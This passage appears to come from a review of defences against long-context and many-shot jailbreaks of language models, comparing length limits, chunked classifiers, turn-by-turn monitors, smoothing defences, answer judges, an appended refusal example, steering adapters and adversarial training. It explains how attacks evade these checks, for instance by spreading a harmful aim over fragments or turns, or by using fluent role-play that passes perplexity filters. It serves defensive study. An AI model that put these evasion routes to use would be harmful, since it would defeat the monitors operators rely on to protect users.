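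Suppose a model receives 1,000 hostile prompts. Half are about 500 tokens long, half are many-shot prompts of 50,000 tokens, and 30% of each kind succeed. Length does not predict success here, yet a cap of 10,000 tokens would stop 150 of the 300 successful attacks. That benefit would last only if attackers could not switch to short prompts, and the correlation between length and success does not measure how easily they can switch. If they all switched and succeeded at the same rate as before, the number of successes would return to 300.

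Safety classifiers miss more harmful text as the input grows, so the failure of length limits does not show that checking a prompt's meaning works. Developers also have other options, such as further training or changes to the model's internal state.

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* takes the opposite position and recommends safeguards at the level of the model's architecture rather than checks on content. But every prompt with meaningless text in that paper also contained a role-play jailbreak and a harmful request, either of which a content check could have caught. So even if length causes a model to fail, a check may still detect the attack from the prompt's content. The recommendation would make sense if meaningless text alone could make a model comply, because a content check would then find nothing.

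Prompt length can matter to a defender in three ways, which need different evidence. If hostile prompts are longer than ordinary ones, length can help detect them. If shortening a hostile prompt makes it fail, length is a cause of its success. Even if neither is true, every defence needs testing at different prompt lengths, because attackers choose how long their prompts are.

### Length as an alarm

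Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is hostile. An operator flags every prompt above some number of tokens, which catches 60% of the hostile prompts and also flags 30% of the ordinary ones. For a million prompts, the results are:

| | Hostile | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 299,700 | 300,300 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 699,300 | 699,700 |

Only 0.2% of the prompts flagged by the length rule are hostile, compared with 0.1% if prompts were flagged at random. For half of the flagged prompts to be hostile, the rule would have to catch the same 60% of hostile prompts while flagging only 0.06% of ordinary ones.

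The operator could still use length to decide which prompts get a more compute-intensive check. That check would have to run on 300,300 prompts to find 600 hostile ones, and the other 400 hostile prompts would not be checked. Because the 300,300 are the longest prompts, they would contain well over 30% of all tokens.

An alarm based on prompt length has to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The correlation that Yu and colleagues found is not evidence that it can, because they compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. The average lengths that Shen and colleagues reported for jailbreaks and ordinary prompts are more relevant, but groups with different averages can still overlap almost completely.

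### Caps on length

Unlike an alarm, a cap on prompt length can stop an attack without identifying it. Anthropic decided against a cap in 2024 to keep long inputs available. It also found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with other known techniques shortened the prompt needed to get a harmful answer, so a cap set just below the length of one attack could still let a combined attack through.

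A cap on prompt length low enough to stop the combined attacks might also block ordinary work. In the many-shot experiments, some prompts of about 2,000 tokens succeeded 90% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, and many everyday documents are longer than that.

Anthropic had more success with classifying and modifying prompts, which in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. This is a single result from an early generation of models, and the company was still examining how these methods affected usefulness and whether variants of the attack could evade them. The result shows that a defence can work against a long attack without shortening the context window.

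### Checking a long prompt in pieces

If a classifier misses a harmful passage because harmless text surrounds it, the operator can show it less text at a time. In LongGuard, Chen and colleagues tested this idea, which they call chunked detection. Their full procedure has four steps:

1. The classifier reads the whole text. If it answers "unsafe", the text is unsafe and the procedure ends.
2. Otherwise, the program looks up a piece size of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words. The researchers chose the best size in advance for each classifier, for each range of lengths, and for prompts and answers separately. For some combinations, the best choice was not to split the text.
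3. The program cuts the text into pieces that do not overlap, and the classifier judges each piece separately.
4. If the classifier labels any piece unsafe, the whole text counts as unsafe.

The table shows average results for six classifiers. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe texts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. A perfect score is 100.

| Test | Whole text only | With pieces |
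|---|---|---|
| Passages in neutral text (F1) | 64.9 | 82.0 |
| Many-shot prompts (detected) | 73.6% | 100% |
| Harmful requests in long benign text (detected) | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| Long answers, first set (F1) | 51.8 | 78.5 |
| Long answers, second set (F1) | 53.6 | 76.0 |

Most of the gain from chunking came at long lengths. As length rose from 256 to 32,768 words, the F1 score for passages in neutral text fell from 82.7 to 40.2 without chunking, but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with it. A single fixed setting for each classifier raised the average over all five tests from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full procedure for choosing sizes raised it only slightly further, to 83.6.

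The gains also varied widely between classifiers. Two versions of Nemotron Guard improved by about 40 points on average, while PolyGuard, which already handled long text fairly well, did not improve. The perfect score on many-shot prompts is less impressive than it looks, because that test contained no safe prompts and a classifier that flagged everything would also have scored 100%.

The main drawback is false alarms. With chunking, the share of safe texts flagged in the neutral-text test rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. The next table shows why, using the average false-alarm rate for two fixed piece sizes, with the number of pieces in brackets.

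| Length in words | 512-word pieces | 64-word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14% (1) | 22% (4) |
| 4,096 | 22% (8) | 44% (64) |
| 32,768 | 35% (64) | 75% (512) |

Each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If each piece of a safe text independently has probability q of causing one, the probability of at least one false alarm in N pieces is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 0.5%, this is 27% for 64 pieces. A harmless prompt that filled GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens would have about 1,350 pieces of 512 words, and the probability would be 99.9%. Classifying the whole text as unsafe because one piece is classified as unsafe therefore cannot work for such prompts unless the classifier is far more accurate on each piece.

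The base-rate problem applies to meaning checks too. The reported scores imply that, with chunking, the classifiers found roughly 85% of unsafe texts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were hostile, about 0.3% of alarms would be correct, hardly better than with the invented length rule. Real traffic could be easier or harder than the test. Some of the safe samples came from benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful, which cause more false alarms than ordinary requests. But Chen and colleagues also removed any filler passage that a classifier had flagged, and nobody does this for a user's documents. An operator could reasonably use an alarm to trigger a second check, but should not block every flagged prompt.

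Chunking also makes the classifier process more tokens, because it reads the text again and receives its instructions with every piece. The researchers found that it processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single check at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768 words.

Their second method leaves the text whole and changes how the classifier reads it. In the attention heads that most consistently give unsafe passages more weight, it widens the existing differences in weight. For example, if a head gives one word three times the weight of another, halving a setting called the temperature raises the ratio to nine. This method raised the F1 score from 64.9 to 76.4, with a false-alarm rate of 21.9% and at most 1.8 times the tokens. It detects less than chunking but needs less computation, and it requires access to the classifier's internals, which operators who rent a classifier don't have.

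### Aims spread over several pieces or turns

Chunked detection works only if at least one piece looks harmful by itself. It can fail when a harmful aim is scattered over several fragments, and LongGuard did not test such prompts. In nearly half of the scattered cases checked in the study of inferred aims, no fragment showed any sign of harm. Even a classifier that judged every piece of those prompts correctly would label every piece safe. Only the first step, which reads the whole text, could catch them, and it is the step that weakens with length.

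A conversation poses a similar problem, because an attacker can divide a request between several messages. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a monitor that scores each turn and keeps a running total:

G(i) = max(0, G(i − 1) + s(i))

Here s(i) is positive when turn i looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation, and negative otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. Several mildly suspicious turns can add up, but if every turn looks ordinary, G keeps returning to zero.

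The researchers ran 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open models, and 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged 306 of these, or 12.1%. It also flagged 523 of the 3,474 other conversations, or 15.1%. Flagging the same number of conversations at random would have caught about 349 successful jailbreaks, so the monitor did slightly worse than chance.

This result does not show that conversation monitors fail in general. The design that Pratap and colleagues adapted had stopped 93% of attacks on a different benchmark, but its published description did not specify how to add up the scores, so they supplied their own rule. Half of their pooled tests used a keyword scorer, which may account for many of the misses, and the other half used a language model. Still, these attacks took only four turns, so spreading an aim across messages can defeat a check without a long context.

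### Fluent prompts and surface defences

Pratap and colleagues also tested five defences against single prompts on the same six models. They used 100 jailbreaks in fluent language from more than 40 public sources. The table shows the average attack success rate.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in several copies, then takes a vote | 15.2% |
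| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what remains | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides some words and has the model fill them in | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt with the same meaning | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | 11.5% |

Most of these defences suit attacks that append an odd string of characters to a request. Such a string breaks easily, sits in one place and looks improbable. A fluent role-play prompt has none of these properties. The perplexity detector, which looks for improbable text, flagged nothing in 3,000 tests.

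The averages depend almost entirely on two models. Without a defence, Granite 4.1 fulfilled 56% of the requests and Phi-4 fulfilled 24%, while the other four refused all of them. Self-Denoised Smoothing had the lowest average because it halved the rate on Granite, although the rate on Phi-4 rose to 36%.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make models less safe. In their main example, the jailbreak success rate on Phi-4 was 24% without SmoothLLM and 38% with it, with a p-value of about 0.03. This is weak evidence because the example could be chosen from 30 combinations of model and defence. Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, yet the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 was 0% without it and 11% with it. Something other than the defence must have caused that rise, perhaps variation between runs, and it could also account for much of the change on Phi-4.

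The failures fit the semantic explanation, because prompts stayed about as effective when they were reworded without changing their meaning. But across the five defences, only the filter inside Erase-and-Check assesses what a prompt is trying to achieve, so the failures are little evidence that judging meaning works. The prompts averaged only about 400 tokens, judging by how much text the researchers deleted, so the audit does not show how any of these defences performs on long inputs.

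### Judging the answer

A defender can also check the model's answer. Jaiswal and colleagues compared five defences on six small models. The most effective used a second model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge each answer before the user saw it. This defence gave the lowest rate of harmful answers on all six models, with 0% on DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and about 9.5% on Llama 3.2 1B.

A filter that searched prompts for known phrases and patterns did worst, letting through harmful answers to about 42% of the prompts on Llama 3.2 3B. Safety rules in the system prompt did little better on that model, at about 39%. Comparing prompts with a database of known attacks left harmful answer rates of roughly 25% to 30% on the larger models. Generating several answers and voting on them improved on the phrase filter but not on the second model.

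The two defences differed in both what they checked and how. The filter looked for phrases in the prompt, while the second model judged the meaning of the answer, so the second model's better results may not come from checking answers instead of prompts. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would have to give the same model the prompt alone, the answer alone, and both. The attack results also don't show how many harmless answers the second model would block. Checking every answer with another model can double the time a user waits.

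When a prompt is long, the answer should still be easier to check than the prompt. The answer to a 100,000-token prompt may have only a few hundred tokens, so any harmful part would be a much larger share of the answer than of the prompt. If a harmful request is scattered across the prompt, an answer that fulfils it also has to bring the fragments together, which may expose an aim that no single part of the prompt revealed.

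The advantage disappears if the checker also reads the prompt. Jaiswal and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both gave their checkers the user's request along with the answer. A checker that sees only the answer avoids this dilution, but it may need the request to interpret a short answer such as "yes, the second one". Checking the answer twice, once with the prompt and once without, might solve this but would cause more false alarms.

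Checking the answer instead of the prompt does not remove the problem of length, because long answers also dilute harmful content. Models that reason before answering can write thousands of tokens, and LongGuard imitates this with two sets of long answers. The researchers took original answers averaging 681 and 810 words and surrounded them with Wikipedia text to reach lengths of up to about 16,000 words. Without chunking, the classifiers did poorly on both sets, as the table of results above shows. Real reasoning may be easier or harder to classify than these answers, because its harmful and harmless steps concern the same subject and no clear boundary separates them.

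### A safety example at the end of the prompt

An operator can defend a model without detecting attacks by adding text that makes the model more likely to refuse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the LongGuard researchers, do this in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. Their method, SafeEnd, appends one fixed example, consisting of a harmful request and a refusal, after the user's prompt.

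The idea of adding a refusal at the end comes from measurements of the model's internal state. As the researchers put more harmful examples before a request, the model's representation of that request moved away from the region typical of harmful requests and towards the region for harmless ones. They argue, using an approximation, that the examples act like a small amount of harmful training within the prompt. If so, the refusal should push the representation back.

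Where the example goes makes a large difference. The table shows attack success on Llama 3.1 8B with 32 harmful shots.

| Position of the safety example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the request | 4.2% |

The same example adds the same number of tokens in every position, so neither its length nor its meaning explains the differences. Quantity also matters less than position, since an older method that inserts ten safety examples left the success rate at 55.0%. In the earlier mixed-shot experiments, one harmful example offset about three safe ones, but all the examples came before the request. A single refusal placed after the request can evidently outweigh dozens of harmful examples.

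The protection also held as the number of harmful shots grew from 32 to 256. Attack success stayed at or below about 4% on all four models in that test, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Needless refusals by Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on the XSTest benchmark, and the method added about 0.05 seconds per query.

Adding the example barely changed results on ordinary tasks; Llama's score on a set of school maths problems, for instance, fell only from 78.1 to 77.8. This suggests that the model still responds to the user's request, and doesn't just appear safe because it responds to the example instead.

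Some of the attack success rates without the defence are inconsistent. For Qwen 2.5 7B with 32 shots, the main results give 39.5%, but the test of longer attacks gives 22.0% and lists 39.5% only as the final value. The size of the improvement at a particular length is therefore uncertain, though the defended rates are low in both places. All the attacks predate SafeEnd, so the results do not show how well it would work against an attacker who expected the extra example.

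### Instructions that fade with distance

Operators usually put their safety instructions in the system prompt, at the opposite end from SafeEnd's example. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested how well such instructions work when other text separates them from an attack. With short prompts, safety instructions protected their main model, Qwen3.5 4B, about as well as changes to the model itself did.

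The researchers then inserted more and more text from old books between the instructions and the attack. The protection weakened, and eventually the model did worse with the instructions than without them. The prompts without instructions contained the same padding, so the added length alone cannot explain why the instructions lost their advantage. Either their greater distance from the attack or their shrinking share of the prompt could explain it.

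Defences that act on the model at every token did not weaken in this way. Lowet and Kurzeja tested three kinds:

- A steering vector adds a fixed quantity to the model's internal state, here one associated with refusal.
- A learned version of the same idea varies the strength of the addition from token to token.
- An adapter makes a small change to the model's weights, which then affects every token.

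The researchers trained the learned versions on about 18,000 artificial documents in which AI characters follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The documents contained no jailbreaks. To remove changes that came only from the documents' style, the researchers also trained a second set on similar documents about careful work, without the ethical content, and subtracted its effect.

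The subtracted versions also worked better against attacks spread over several turns, raising the share that the model resisted by about 30 percentage points, compared with about 15 for the versions without subtraction. System instructions were much less effective against these attacks.

At the strength used in the main tests, the subtracted versions raised needless refusals by 10 to 18 points on benchmarks of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. They also lowered scores on coding and tool use. An operator can turn the strength down, or raise it only for conversations that another check has flagged. Both options reduce needless refusals but give up some protection.

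These results concern models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the effects were smaller and more variable in the three other model families tested. The results give some support to calls for safeguards inside the model, since a defence that acts at every token doesn't depend on its position in the prompt. But they don't show that written safeguards are useless in a long context. SafeEnd's example worked well when it came last, and GPT-5.5 broke a user's rule far less often when the rule appeared again with the final task. A developer without access to the model's weights could repeat the safety instructions near the end and test whether that is enough.

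### Training for longer attacks

Developers can also train a model in advance to resist attacks. Training on long examples takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether training on short ones also protects against long attacks.

The square-root rule from *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* is hopeful for text appended to a request. It comes from a theoretical limit on the model's error, which depends on this ratio:

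√(attack length) / training length

If a developer trains a model against attacks that append 20 tokens, the ratio of the square root of the attack length to the training length is 0.5 for an attack of 100 tokens and 5 for one of 10,000. In experiments on open models, attacks tended to succeed more often when this ratio was higher. The theory gives the rate at which the training length must grow as attacks get longer, but not the training length at which a particular model becomes safe.

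In the mathematical part, which analyses a simplified model on a regression task, length means the number of corrupted examples in the prompt. That resembles a many-shot attack more than an appended string. The experiments on real language models covered only appended text, so they are not evidence that training on a few dozen harmful shots protects against thousands.

Anthropic got a less encouraging result in 2024, when it trained a model to refuse many-shot prompts. The attack then needed more examples, but the model still eventually gave harmful answers. This is compatible with the square-root rule, under which training on attacks of a fixed length also stops protecting a model once the attack is long enough.

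Training on short examples may also fail when the long text is a document instead of an attack string. In *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs*, which is separate from the benchmark of the same name by Lu and colleagues, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. In some examples only the question was harmful or misleading, while in others part or all of the accompanying text was harmful too.

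The researchers compared this set with two ordinary collections of short safety examples, each mixed with long examples unrelated to safety. Models trained on these mixtures improved only a little on a test of long-context safety. The researchers then removed the long texts from their own examples but kept the questions and answers. Training on this version also helped less than training on the full set.

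That control is useful because the safe answers were identical. However, removing a document removes its content as well as its length, so the experiment does not show that length itself makes long training examples better. Replacing the documents with unrelated text of the same length would help separate the effects of length and content. The test was also multiple-choice, and half of its ten tasks resembled training tasks. A model that picks the safe option from a list might still write a harmful answer to an open-ended question.

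### Length as a test condition

An operator who compares defences on typical traffic can choose the wrong one. Suppose two defences stop the following shares of attacks (the numbers are invented).

| Defence | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 30% |
| B | 88% | 87% | 80% |

If 90% of the attacks in the operator's test are 1,000 tokens long, 9% are 10,000 and 1% are 100,000, defence A stops 93% of them and defence B stops 88%. But an attacker who discovers that A is weak against long prompts can send only those, and A will then stop 30% of them. The operator should therefore compare the defences at the length where each does worst.

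The share of attacks a defence stops can misrepresent the remaining risk, because length can also make the attacks themselves less effective. Suppose that 40% of attacks succeed at 1,000 tokens and 5% at 100,000 without a defence, and that a defence stops 95% of attacks at the short length and 30% at the long one. If it stops attacks that would have succeeded as often as those that would have failed, 2% of all attacks still succeed at the short length and 3.5% at the long one. The gap between 95% and 30% greatly exaggerates this difference in risk. Researchers can instead measure attack success with the defence in place at each length. They also need to count false alarms at each length, since a defence like chunked detection can keep finding attacks in longer prompts while raising many more false alarms.

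Few tests use prompts as long as current models accept. The longest many-shot prompts in LongGuard had nearly 60,000 words, or roughly 80,000 tokens, which is less than a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's input limit.
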